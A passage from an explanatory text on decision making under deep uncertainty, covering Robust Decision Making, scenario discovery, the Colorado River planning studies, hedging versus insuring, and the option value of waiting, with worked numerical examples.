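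Analysts can combine this sample with other lists. In a 2016 study of international support for clean technology, Molina-Perez took a Latin hypercube sample of 300 settings for seven technological factors and paired each setting with each of 12 climate models. This produced 3,600 futures for testing seven policies and a baseline with no further action.

Robalino and Lempert instead built their sample by taking a plausible range for each of their 30 quantities from published research and keeping only combinations that reproduced the past fifty years of economic growth and energy use in their model. A search program then selected the most varied set of these combinations it could find, yielding 1,611 futures. Although all of them matched the same history, their projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

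The analysts then run every policy in every future and record the results, which is simple but takes a lot of computing. Robalino and Lempert had four policies (no action, a tax, a subsidy, and a tax and subsidy together), so they needed 6,444 runs. They could see straight away that the tax and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two. Choosing between the tax and the combined policy was harder, and required them to find out in which futures each did better.

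### Finding what the failures have in common

A database with thousands of results is not much use to a minister, so analysts use *scenario discovery* to find a short description of the futures in which a policy fails, such as "demand grows quickly and rainfall drops". Groves and Lempert introduced the method in 2007. Traditional scenario planners write a few stories about the future and then ask how a plan would do in each. Scenario discovery bases the stories on the futures in which the plan fails, which gives planners less room to choose stories that make the plan look good.

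Analysts often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. Suppose the coastal town tests its low dike in 1,000 futures that differ in sea level, storm strength, building costs and the value of property on the seafront. The dike goes over budget in 200 of them. PRIM looks for a "box" that is rich in failures, where a box is a set of limits on some of the uncertain quantities. It works as follows:

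1. The box starts with all 1,000 runs in it, so 20 per cent of the runs in the box are failures.
2. The algorithm tries cutting a thin slice, such as 5 per cent of the runs, from the low end or the high end of each quantity. With four quantities there are eight possible cuts.
3. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If the 50 runs with the smallest rise in sea level contain no failures, removing them raises the share to 200/950, or 21 per cent.
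4. It repeats the process on the smaller box. At 5 per cent a time, it takes about 37 cuts to get down to 150 runs.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes so little that one poor early cut does limited harm. It produces a series of shrinking boxes, which the analyst compares on *coverage*, the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and *density*, the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose one box is limited to futures in which sea level rises more than 70 centimetres and property values double. If it holds 150 runs, including 120 of the 200 failures, its coverage is 120/200, or 60 per cent, and its density is 120/150, or 80 per cent.

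Improving one measure usually worsens the other. If the algorithm keeps cutting until the box has 60 runs, and the dike fails in 57 of them, density rises to 95 per cent but coverage falls to 28.5 per cent. The analyst also wants as few limits as possible, since people can remember and discuss two but not nine. She can set aside the 150 runs in her chosen box and search the other 850 for a second box that explains some of the remaining 80 failures.

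Density, like the count of failures in the Inland Empire study, is a share of the runs, not a probability. PRIM handles some patterns badly. If a water plan fails whenever demand exceeds supply, the boundary between success and failure runs diagonally across the range of futures, and a rectangular box fits it poorly. Lempert notes that analysts sometimes deal with this by first combining the original quantities into new ones. They may also use a different algorithm, such as a classification tree, which splits the runs into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions.

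### Comparing trade-offs and revising the policy

Once people know where a policy fails, they can compare it with the alternatives in those futures and in others. RDM analysts often count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below a limit, which combines two of the rules that the coastal town tried, but they can use other rules. Lempert treats the choice of rule as part of framing the problem, because the same policies can rank differently under different definitions of robustness.

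Scenario discovery did not exist when Robalino and Lempert did their carbon study, so they looked for the inputs with the strongest statistical link to mid-century emissions. The five they found were the damage from climate change and four factors that affect how readily new technology spreads, such as how quickly it gets cheaper as more people buy it and how much buyers learn from one another. The tax alone did better if technology spread easily and climate damage was low, and otherwise the combined policy did better. Leaving out a subsidy that was needed led to much larger losses than adding one that was not.

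The analysts then reintroduced probabilities. They plotted the chance of serious climate damage against the chance of obstacles to new technology, and marked where each policy had the better expected result. Readers could find their own estimates on the chart and see which policy they favored. The combined policy had the better expected result over more of the chart, so people with quite different opinions could support it.

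Analysts revise a policy by adding measures aimed at the failures they have found. These measures are often actions to take later if certain warning signs appear, and planners have developed methods for sequencing them. In the Inland Empire water study, for example, RAND researchers tested nine adaptive strategies as well as the agency's original plan, according to the website Uncertain Futures.

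The analysts should also try to prove themselves wrong. Robalino and Lempert based their conclusion on only six of the 30 uncertain quantities, then used a program to search the others for a future that would overturn it. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found nothing. Such a search is better than stopping at the first agreeable answer, but it gives no general rule for when to stop. Lempert lists as an open question whether the process reaches the same answer from different starting points, or whether two teams that frame a problem differently might recommend different policies.

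### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the south-western United States and Mexico. A 1922 compact gives the four upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) rights to 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and the three downstream states (Arizona, California and Nevada) rights to the same amount. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,233 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico, for a total of 16.5 million. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the river's natural flow at Lees Ferry in Arizona averaged only 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, and 12.4 million from 2000.

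In 2010 the bureau, the federal agency that runs the big dams, began a study with the seven states of how the river would meet demand over the next 50 years. It asked RAND to try RDM on the problem, then used the method for the study's main analysis. The team combined records of past flow, reconstructions of older flows and climate projections with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation. This produced 23,508 futures, which the team simulated month by month up to 2060 using the bureau's planning model.

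The team focused on the goals of delivering an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year from the upper basin over any ten years and keeping the surface of Lake Mead, the main downstream reservoir, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. Existing management missed these goals in many of the futures. Using scenario discovery, the team found that the lower basin was vulnerable when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. This corresponded to warming of at least 2 degrees Fahrenheit without an increase in rain and snow of 5 per cent or more. The team called the scenario "Low Historical Supply" because the basin had already seen such conditions. The upper basin's main vulnerability appeared only in projections of a drier climate.

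Next, the states and other participants put together four portfolios of projects. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third included every project in either of those, and the fourth only the projects in both. A simulated manager checked the level of the two main reservoirs and the past five years of flow. When these dropped below set thresholds, the manager started the next project on the list, which was ordered by how much water each project provided for the money.

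The team ran each portfolio in all 23,508 futures. In those where the river was drying up, the reliability portfolio and the portfolio that included every option left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. The common portfolio limited costs and contained the projects most participants could accept, but it reduced the risk less.

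Bloom extended the analysis at RAND in 2015 by varying how readily the manager would start new projects. He also tested two fixed plans. Building every project caused the most regret in wet futures, and building nothing new caused the most in dry ones. The adaptive versions were more balanced across futures, but none was best in all of them. Bloom also found that the whole list of projects would probably be inadequate if the chance of a severe decline in flow was about 30 per cent or more. The basin would then need bigger changes, such as water markets, different pricing or new technology.

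After the 2012 study, the bureau and the states went ahead with developing the projects with the least regret. The drought continued, and the ten years from 2012 to 2021 were the driest on record, with an average flow of 11.8 million acre-feet. The rules for sharing shortages were due to expire in 2026, so the bureau had to analyse the river again. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), an environmental impact statement, traces its method to the 2012 work with RAND. The bureau has funded research into better forecasts since 2004 but reports only limited improvement. In its view, earlier forecasts based on probabilities failed to convey the real danger and contributed to the lack of protection against the drought.

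The new analysis tested six alternatives, including one with no action, in 400 futures. The bureau sorted the results for the next ten years into four groups by how dry the river was, from conditions like the past decade's to an average flow below 10 million acre-feet. It found that no set of rules could do best at keeping reservoir levels up, limiting cuts to users and generating hydropower all at once. In the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

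The seven states did not reach an agreement in four years of talks. In August 2026 the federal government adopted the bureau's preferred alternative, a ten-year framework under which it will normally set detailed rules two years at a time. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that Lake Powell and Lake Mead had reached record lows in the preceding weeks. The first set of rules cuts the three downstream states' use from 7.5 million to 6.25 million acre-feet a year. Arizona loses 27.1 per cent of its usual allocation, Nevada 16.7 per cent and California 10 per cent, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). Nevada and two of its water agencies sued within days, claiming among other things that the government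 did not consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

### Many objectives and newer tools

The Colorado participants designed their portfolios themselves. In *many-objective RDM*, which Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, an algorithm generates the policies. It starts with a varied set, combines and alters the more successful ones, and repeats this over many generations. It keeps the policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, so participants don't have to decide in advance how much reliability is worth in dollars. The analysts then test these policies in many futures. Four cities in North Carolina (Raleigh, Durham, Chapel Hill and Cary) have used this approach to coordinate their water plans, although each has its own objectives.

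The algorithm usually looks for good policies in a single best-estimate future, and the analysts test them for robustness only afterwards. They may therefore never test a policy that is slightly worse in the expected future but much safer in others. Lempert would like future versions to select policies for robustness from the start. That requires thousands of runs for each of thousands of futures, which is often too much computing for a realistic model.

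Recent work on the Colorado has improved the selection of futures. Researchers at Utah State University found that none of the bureau's existing sets of river flows combined a long-term decline with swings between wet and dry years that stayed as large as before or grew. They built a set of 100 futures to fill the gap and published the method in 2025. The bureau added 100 more from recent records and climate models. An algorithm then picked the other 200 from two larger collections, choosing each to differ as much as possible from those already selected on 13 statistics, such as the driest five years and the wettest single year. The bureau also put a tool online that let anyone design operating rules for the reservoirs and submit ideas based on the results.

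Building the model is often the most expensive part of RDM, and Lempert says the cost puts the method out of reach for many decision-makers. In 2019 he called for research into a cheaper "RDM-lite", in which experts and participants would quickly build a simple model. Language models can now write much of the code for a simulation and suggest entries for the XLRM lists, so they should make a first version cheaper. But a plausible but mistaken equation would affect every run, so someone who knows the system would still have to check the model line by line.

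### Objections and replies

Critics can argue that RDM still uses probabilities. Suppose the town's dike fails whenever the sea rises more than 80 centimetres. If the analyst samples rises evenly from 0 to 100 centimetres, the dike fails in 20 per cent of futures. If she samples from 0 to 160, it fails in 50 per cent. A council that ranks its options by the share of futures in which they succeed might therefore choose a different option because the sampling range changed, even though the dike and the sea did not. This ranking gives every sampled future equal weight, and those weights act as probabilities, as they did in Laplace's rule.

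The 400 futures for the Colorado are a practical example. One of the larger collections contained 5,600 possible sequences of river flow, and the Bureau of Reclamation removed 996 very wet ones before sampling from it. Its analysts explain that they wanted to keep "dubious high flows" from making the whole set wetter. That is probably sensible for a river in a long drought, but it is a decision about which futures are believable, and it affects every average taken across the set.

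Practitioners reply that they do not use the count of failures as a forecast. The Bureau of Reclamation describes its approach as non-probabilistic, and says scientists have not agreed on how likely any given level of flow is. The most useful result is the boundary between success and failure, which is 80 centimetres in both of the town's samples. Readers can decide for themselves how likely the sea is to cross it. Similarly, someone who expects a very dry decade can look at the results for that group alone among the bureau's four. This reply works well when people use the boundaries, but it is weaker when a report ranks policies by their average success across all futures. Even within one of the bureau's groups, the averages depend on which futures are in it.

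A more serious problem is that the model may be wrong in every run. Varying the inputs of the *Limits to Growth* model would never have added the prices that economists said were missing. Robalino and Lempert's search for counter-examples could likewise find only futures that their equations allowed. They also ruled out any future in which technology spread faster than it ever had. That restriction keeps a model realistic as long as the future resembles the past, but it excludes the futures that matter most if the pace of change is in dispute.

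RDM's defenders say that they need a model only for comparing policies, which is less demanding than predicting the outcome. A model may rank two policies correctly even if its estimates of both outcomes are wrong. Analysts can also treat the relationships in a model as uncertain, as Molina-Perez did by using 12 climate models. This helps if the rival theories already exist as models, but not if nobody has thought of the mechanism. Running a single model thousands of times can also make it look more thoroughly tested than it is.

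Robust Decision Making also requires a definition of failure. In 2012 the Colorado team set the limit for Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. The main comparison in 2026 used 975 feet, which is 25 feet above the level at which Hoover Dam can no longer produce electricity. A policy that keeps the lake at 980 feet would fail the 2012 test but pass the 2026 one. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges that it chose the 25-foot margin for analysis and that managers might act at a different level.

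The usual reply is that participants choose the thresholds openly at the start and can change them when they see the results, and that physical limits, such as those of the dam's turbines, can guide the choice. Both points are fair, but many public decisions have no comparable physical limit, and a group with more influence over the framing can get a threshold that favours its preferred policy.

There is also little evidence that people who use RDM make better decisions. Lempert cites a few laboratory experiments and field studies of the tools, and says the field needs much more work of this kind. Most of the other evidence is about take-up. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American utilities, recommended similar methods as best practice in 2015. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *2019 IEUA Climate Change Action Plan* includes a RAND memorandum on making its water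 supply more resilient, so the agency was still using RAND's analysis 14 years after the plan that RAND first tested. This suggests that water managers find the work useful, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions because of it.

Practitioners answer that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome alone, because a reasonable choice can turn out badly and a foolish one well. Lempert would look at the process instead: whether people were clear about their goals, used good evidence, considered a wide range of views and followed rules that everyone accepted. The Colorado case only partly supports this answer. The 2012 study correctly warned that a long drought would endanger Lake Mead, well before the lake reached its record low. But RDM's main attraction is that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do. After 14 years of such analysis, the states could not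 agree, and one went to court. They disagreed mainly about who should give up water, and a better description of the possible futures does not settle that. To find out whether RDM improves decisions in general, researchers would need to compare many similar agencies, some using it and some not, over the decades their plans cover.

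## The difference between hedging and insuring

Once analysts have found the futures in which a policy fails, they have to decide what to add to it. Some additions protect people in the bad futures by making them worse off in the good ones. Others cost a fixed amount whatever happens and help only if a bad future arrives. People often call both "hedging", although their costs vary differently across futures and they fail in different ways.

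Finance has the clearest account of the difference. In their textbook *Finance* (1998), the economists Zvi Bodie and Robert Merton say that hedging removes the risk of a loss by giving up the chance of a gain, while insuring removes that risk in exchange for a premium and keeps the chance of a gain. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Hedging Financial Risk* (2005) teach the same distinction and describe the premium as "a small certain loss".

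### A farmer with 100 bushels

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, an essay on planning for a future with dangerous AI, gives the example of a farmer who expects to grow 100 bushels of wheat at a total cost of $550. Wheat will sell for between $4 and $8 a bushel. If she does nothing, her result will range from a loss of $150 to a profit of $250, and she will lose money at any price below $5.50.

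She could sell the crop forward, which means agreeing now to deliver it at harvest for $6 a bushel. That fixes her profit at $50. She may pay nothing for this agreement, because a miller who needs to buy wheat has the opposite worry and also wants a fixed price. Her cost comes later, if wheat rises above $6 and she still gets $6. The Chicago Fed's *Understanding Derivatives* gives the example of a company that was owed money in a foreign currency. The hedge cost less than 3 euros and protected the company from a possible loss of about 254,000 euros, but the company would have missed out on any profit if the exchange rate had moved in its favour.

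The farmer could instead buy a *put option*, which gives her the right, but not the obligation, to sell at $6. If the market price at harvest, P, is below $6, the option is worth 6 − P per bushel. Otherwise it is worth nothing. In the Boston Fed's notation, its value is max(6 − P, 0). Suppose she pays a premium of $0.60 a bushel, or $60 in total. The table shows her profit in dollars.

| Price at harvest | No cover | Forward sale | Put option |
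|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | −150 | 50 | −10 |
| $5 | −50 | 50 | −10 |
| $6 | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| $7 | 150 | 50 | 90 |
| $8 | 250 | 50 | 190 |

The put leaves her better off than no cover if wheat ends up below $5.40, and better off than the forward sale if it ends up above $6.60. Between those prices, it is the worst of the three choices. If all prices from $4 to $8 are equally likely, the put is worthless half the time and worth an average of $1 a bushel the other half, so a fair premium would be $0.50. The extra $0.10 pays the seller for taking on the risk.

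In hindsight, the put is never the farmer's best choice. The forward sale does best at any price below $6, and no cover does best at any price above it. But the put always earns exactly $60 less than the best choice, whereas each of the others can earn up to $200 less. Savage's minimax regret rule therefore selects the put. Wald's rule selects the forward sale because its worst result is a profit of $50. If all prices are equally likely, the put has an average profit of $40, compared with $50 for each of the others.

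She could also sell only part of the crop forward. Selling half reduces her largest regret to $100, the lowest she can get by hedging alone. By Savage's rule, insurance is therefore better if it costs less than $1 a bushel, even though a buyer who trusted the odds would pay no more than $0.50.

### Other meanings of the words

Actuaries, economists and policy analysts use "hedging" and "insuring" differently. Edwalds (2021), in *Risk Transfer*, distinguishes the two by how each reduces risk. An insurer pools many similar, roughly uncorrelated risks, such as house fires, because their total is easier to predict than any single loss. Hedging deals with a risk that affects many people at once, such as a change in interest rates. Pooling these risks does not make them more predictable, so the market divides them into small pieces and sells them to people who have the opposite risk or who will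 accept more risk for a price.

By this definition the farmer's put is a hedge, because it covers a price that affects every wheat grower. Edwalds adds that an insurer becomes safer as it takes on more risks of the same kind, while an investor who does the same with hedgeable risks becomes less safe. An insurer that covered every car in America would face very little risk relative to its size. Long Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, became the dominant seller of put options that would pay out only if the stock market fell steeply, and found it had taken on an enormous risk.

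Other authors treat insurance as a form of hedging. In *Hedging*, van der Wijst (2013) calls buying insurance the simplest way to hedge a risk. This usage is closer to everyday speech, as when the philosopher Toby Ord writes about hedging against the early arrival of very capable AI.

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker described two ways to manage risk without an insurer. *Self-insurance* makes a loss smaller if it happens, and *self-protection* makes it less likely to happen. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) applies these terms to health. Checking for early signs of a serious illness is self-insurance, because finding it early makes it less severe, while exercising to avoid falling ill is self-protection.

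Reducing the size of a loss and reducing its probability can lower the average loss by the same amount and still leave people with different risks. Suppose a factory has a 10 per cent chance of a fire that would cost $100 million, an average loss of $10 million. Sprinklers that halve the damage and a safety programme that halves the chance of a fire would each reduce the average to $5 million. But the worst loss would fall to $50 million with the sprinklers and stay at $100 million with the safety programme. The programme's benefit also depends on a change in probability, which is hard to verify if people disagree about the original probability. Under Wald's rule, the programme has no value unless it eliminates the chance of a fire.

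Policy analysts make a similar distinction under different names. At RAND, James Dewar developed Assumption-Based Planning, the method behind the US Army's search for load-bearing assumptions. In his terms, a *shaping action* helps control whether an assumption holds, and a *hedging action* prepares an organisation in case the assumption fails. If an army's plan assumes it can use an ally's port, signing a treaty with the ally is a shaping action, and practising how to unload ships on a beach is a hedging action. Shaping is therefore close to self-protection, and hedging in Dewar's sense to self-insurance.

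In the adaptive policymaking of Warren Walker and his colleagues, planners look for ways their own policy could do harm. They take mitigating actions against effects they are sure of, and hedging actions to spread or reduce the risk of effects they are unsure of. For a new runway, they might soundproof nearby houses as a mitigating action, because the noise is certain, and build the terminal in stages as a hedging action, because the passengers might not come.

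Unlike Bodie and Merton, neither Dewar nor Walker asks whether a hedging action gives up a gain. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* describes carrying an umbrella on a hike as a bet on rain, and so as a kind of hedge. In Bodie and Merton's terms, the umbrella is insurance, because its weight is the premium and the hiker still enjoys the sunshine if it doesn't rain.

### Four questions for a policy

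In policy, a *hedge* is an action taken now that narrows the spread of outcomes by improving them in some futures and worsening them in others. *Insurance* is a fixed cost paid now for protection, or for a power to act, that takes effect only if a specified bad future arrives. Suppose an agency runs a reservoir above a town that a big storm could flood. It can hedge by keeping the lake low throughout the storm season to leave room for floodwater, or insure by building an extra spillway with gates that can release water safely around the town. Four questions help to tell hedging and insuring apart.

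| Question | Keeping the lake low | Building the spillway |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agency bear the cost? | Mainly in years with no flood, when it has less water to sell | Every year, in about the same amount |
| Does it keep the upside? | No, it gives up water that would be valuable in a dry summer | Yes, the lake can stay full |
| Does anyone have to activate it? | No, the empty space is already there | Yes, staff have to open the gates in time |
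| Who pays out? | Nobody, because the lake can absorb the flood | The agency, with its own equipment and staff |

Keeping the lake low is a hedge and building the spillway is insurance. The answer to the first question depends on whether the cost grows as the future gets better, because a premium also makes the good futures slightly worse. Compared with no cover, the farmer's forward sale costs her nothing if wheat is at $6 and $200 if it is at $8, while the put costs her $60 at either price. The low lake likewise costs the agency most in a drought, when farms would pay the most for water, while the spillway costs the same in a drought as in an ordinary year.

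The second question matters most when the upside is large. An agency with plenty of water loses little by keeping the lake low, but one that supplies a dry region may lose a lot. Insurance also lets the agency delay the costly step until it knows more, which can itself be valuable.

Insurance's main weakness in policy is that someone has to activate it. A forward sale or a low lake protects people even if nobody notices the danger coming, but the spillway protects them only if someone recognises the storm, has the authority to open the gates and does so in time. Financial insurance is easier to activate because the farmer can see the price of wheat and needs nobody's permission to use her put.

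The four answers do not always agree. The coastal town's high dike costs $60 million however far the sea rises, and the town keeps the use of its seafront, so on cost the dike resembles insurance. But like the low lake, it works without anyone activating it. A council comparing it with an emergency barrier would need to know both facts, and calling the dike "insurance" would leave out the second.

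### How hedges and insurance fail

A hedge can be matched to the wrong risk. Farmers often hedge with futures, which are standardised forward contracts traded on an exchange. These contracts specify a place of delivery and a quality of wheat, so their price may differ from the price at a farmer's local market. *Hedging to reduce crop price risk* points out that Australian farmers do not grow the types of wheat that American futures contracts cover. The prices of Australian and American wheat tend to move together, but far from perfectly, so the contract cancels out less of the farmer's risk.

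Insurance that pays out on an index has the same weakness. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Managing Risk in Farming* describes a farmer with a put option at $3.00 a bushel. Futures fall to $2.80, so the option pays her $0.20. But her local price is $2.70, so she ends up with $2.90 before the premium, ten cents less than the price she thought she had insured.

The mismatch is worse when the hedge covers the price but the harvest fails. Suppose a drought halves the wheat farmer's crop to 50 bushels and pushes the price up to $8. She sells her wheat for $400, but she has promised 100 bushels at $6, so she loses $200 on the forward contract. After costs, she has lost $350, whereas she would have lost $150 without the hedge. The USDA Economic Research Service explains that how well a forward sale works depends on how much a farmer's yield varies and how that yield relates to the price.

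Meulbroek (2002), in *Integrated Risk Management for the Firm*, describes how hard it can be to identify the right risk. When Jaguar was an independent carmaker, it built its cars in Britain and made more than half its revenue in the United States, so the pound-dollar exchange rate was an obvious risk. But its main competitors in the United States were German, and they largely set the price of luxury cars there. Jaguar was therefore also exposed to the mark-dollar exchange rate, although it neither built nor sold cars in Germany. Meulbroek argues that hedging contracts are useful only for risks whose type and size managers can foresee. Under deep uncertainty, people may not be able to foresee either.

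Insurance can also fail to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some firms sold credit derivatives that guaranteed mortgage debt. According to Saylor Academy, a publisher of free textbooks, the guarantors did not have enough money when the mortgages defaulted, so others who were counting on the payments defaulted too. Regulators try to prevent this by making insurers hold capital, and exchanges require traders to deposit more money as their possible losses grow. A public agency has no such supervisor for its emergency plans. It may not discover until a storm arrives that its spillway gates have rusted or that no one is sure who may order them open.

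Buyers can also stop paying their premiums. If a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 60 per cent. An agency that has paid for a spillway for a decade will therefore probably not have needed it, and a finance minister looking for savings will notice. If the agency stops maintaining the gates, that decision will seem right until there is a flood. Many people never buy cover for rare disasters. Ehrlich and Yin report that only 17 per cent of homeowners in California had earthquake insurance. They argue that going without it can be reasonable, because the price may be too high for someone at low risk or because people have other ways to limit the damage.

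Hedges also come under pressure, but when things are going well and everyone can see the gain that the holder gave up. The farmer may be tempted to abandon her hedge once wheat reaches $7. She may even be forced to, since futures exchanges settle gains and losses every day. If wheat rises to $8 before the harvest, she has to pay $200 at once, although she will not earn the matching $200 until she sells the crop.

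Protected people may also take more risks. Edwalds uses "morale hazard" for carelessness after buying insurance and "moral hazard" for deliberate fraud, while most economists use "moral hazard" for both. Insurers limit both by making customers bear part of any loss. Public policy can also encourage risk-taking, even without an insurance contract. If the coastal town builds its dike and people then build more houses on the seafront, a flood that overtops the dike will do more damage than before. Similarly, a regulator that believes it can halt a dangerous activity within a day may allow more of it. The extra risk is reasonable if the regulator can actually halt the activity, but it may never have tested that power in practice.

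### When there is no outside insurer

Spence and Zeckhauser's *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action* describes insurance as an agreement that people who turn out to be fortunate will transfer resources to those who are less so. This works only if enough people are fortunate. When one policyholder's house burns down, thousands of others still have theirs and can help pay for the loss. When a catastrophe hits a whole society, nobody is left unharmed to pay.

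*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* considers a default by the United States government on its debt. The author would like to make a bet that pays off in that event, but thinks any firm that accepted it would collapse along with the rest of the financial system. The essay suggests food, gold and guns instead. Betting on human extinction is harder still, since nobody would be left to collect. The discussion under the essay describes a wager about the end of the world between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan as mainly symbolic, because Yudkowsky could not use the money if he won.

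Governments can insure against some disasters that are too big for private insurers. Congress could back the insurers of commercial property against terrorism because even a terrible attack would leave most of the American tax base intact. A small country hit by a hurricane can get help from its neighbours. But money is useful only if someone can still supply what it buys. A government with a trillion dollars cannot buy more vaccine during an epidemic than the world's factories can make, and it cannot use the money to undo deaths.

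For a society-wide catastrophe, therefore, policy insurance has to mean capacity prepared in advance, such as trained staff, equipment and legal powers. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms this is self-insurance, because society limits its own loss. The premium is the cost of keeping the capacity ready, and the payout is whatever that capacity can do when the catastrophe happens. A government that wants to be able to respond to dangerous AI systems has to prepare in the same way, because it could not acquire the necessary inspectors, technical knowledge and legal authority at short notice.

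Meulbroek's advice to companies suggests what kind of capacity to build when nobody can foresee the threat in detail. She distinguishes contracts aimed at specific risks from low debt, which helps a company survive almost any setback because it has fewer fixed payments to make. She recommends less debt for companies with more risk that they cannot measure accurately or pass on to someone else. In government, the closest equivalent to low debt is staff and equipment that can deal with several kinds of emergency. They will probably handle any one emergency less well than a specialised team, but they will still be useful if planners prepared for the wrong one.

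Prepared capacity is no help if the catastrophe destroys it or happens too fast for anyone to use it. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* notes that "for some things, there is no umbrella". In those cases, the only options are to make the event less likely or to accept a hedge that is already working when it happens.

### Are they two ends of one scale?

A financial economist might object that hedging and insuring are the same activity in different amounts. The farmer can take a position between the forward sale and no cover by buying a put at $5 and selling the right to buy her wheat at $7. If all prices from $4 to $8 are equally likely, both rights have a fair value of $0.125 a bushel, so the premiums cancel out. She ends up with between a $50 loss and a $150 profit. If she moves both prices to $6, she has recreated the forward sale. A forward sale is therefore a put option whose premium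 she pays by selling any gain above $6.

The objection goes further, because she can also reproduce the effect of a put by hedging repeatedly. Suppose the forward price starts at $6 and moves up or down by $1 twice before the harvest. She begins by selling 50 bushels forward at $6. If the price falls to $5, she sells the other 50, which secures $550 and means she will break even whatever happens next. If the price rises to $7, she buys back her first 50 bushels at a loss of $50 and waits. She will make $200 if wheat ends at $8 and break even if it returns to $6. A put that costs $0.50 a bushel would give the same results.

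The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton built the modern theory of option prices on this idea in 1973. In the University of Washington slides, an option to buy a share is likewise a holding of the share minus a bank loan, and the size of the holding has to change as the price moves. So the objection is correct in a market where people can trade continually and in any amount.

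The farmer's substitute for a put fails if she cannot adjust in time. If wheat drops from $6 to $4 overnight, she has sold only half her crop at $6 and has to sell the rest at $4, so she loses $50 instead of breaking even. The method also has no fixed cost, because if she keeps to the same rule until the harvest, she loses $50 each time the price leaves $6 and comes back. To price the put correctly in advance, she would have to know how much the price was going to move. The buyer of a real put passes that uncertainty to the seller, which is worth most when people cannot agree on how uncertain the future is.

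Policies are usually harder to adjust than a holding of wheat contracts. A legislature cannot tighten a law by 1 per cent each time a forecast gets worse. A factory that closes as a precaution may lose staff and customers that it cannot win back by reopening. When policies can change only slowly and in large steps, a government can't count on a series of small hedges to work like insurance. It has to pay for the capacity to respond beforehand or accept the drawbacks of a permanent hedge.

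The distinction matters less when the response is fast compared with the threat. Suppose the reservoir has to be 20 per cent below full to absorb a flood, and the agency can safely release 2 per cent of the water a day. If the danger is melting snow and the agency has a month's warning, it can keep the lake full and lower it when the forecast worsens, which gives it much the same protection as the spillway. With three days' warning of a storm, it can lower the lake by only 6 per cent, so it needs to have kept the lake low all season or already built the spillway.

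## When to act, when to wait, and how to set triggers

With a month's warning, the reservoir agency can keep its lake full and release water only when a flood is coming. Governments often hope to handle other dangers the same way, by waiting until they know more. Whether they should wait depends on how much they will learn, what could go wrong in the meantime, and how long a response would take once they decide to act.

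### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can build on wild land now or decide again in ten years. Nobody can restore the land once it is built on, but a government that waits can still build after learning more about what the land is worth in its natural state. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to hold back from such a project. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year.

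Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation. Let B(1, θ) be the later benefit with the land developed and B(0, θ) the benefit with it preserved, where θ stands for the facts that the government will have learned by then. If it waits, it can pick the larger benefit after it learns θ. If it ignores the chance to learn, it picks whichever benefit is larger on average. *Quasi-option value* is the difference between the two results, where E means the average over all possible values of θ:

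E[ max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)} ] − max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }.

The value of keeping a choice open can't be negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can always do at least as well as someone who chose before. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, simply used the averages.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, treating the chance to invest as a *real option*, which, like the farmer's put, gives its holder a right but no obligation. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's output is worth $1,100 on average, so building now yields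 an expected profit of $100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price goes up, and its profit will then be $650. Given the even odds and a year's discounting, the expected profit from waiting is $295 today, so the option to wait is worth $195 more than building now.

According to the OECD, waiting has this extra value only if the results are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. People who can learn only by trying something gain no information by waiting.

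### A rule that is hard to undo

Suppose a government is considering an irreversible rule on AI. The rule is worth 100 if AI capabilities grow fast, because it prevents serious damage, and −80 if they grow slowly, because it holds back useful work without any benefit. Both outcomes are equally likely. Waiting a year loses 10 but reveals whether growth is fast or slow.

| Choice | Fast growth | Slow growth | Average |
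|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Never adopt it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

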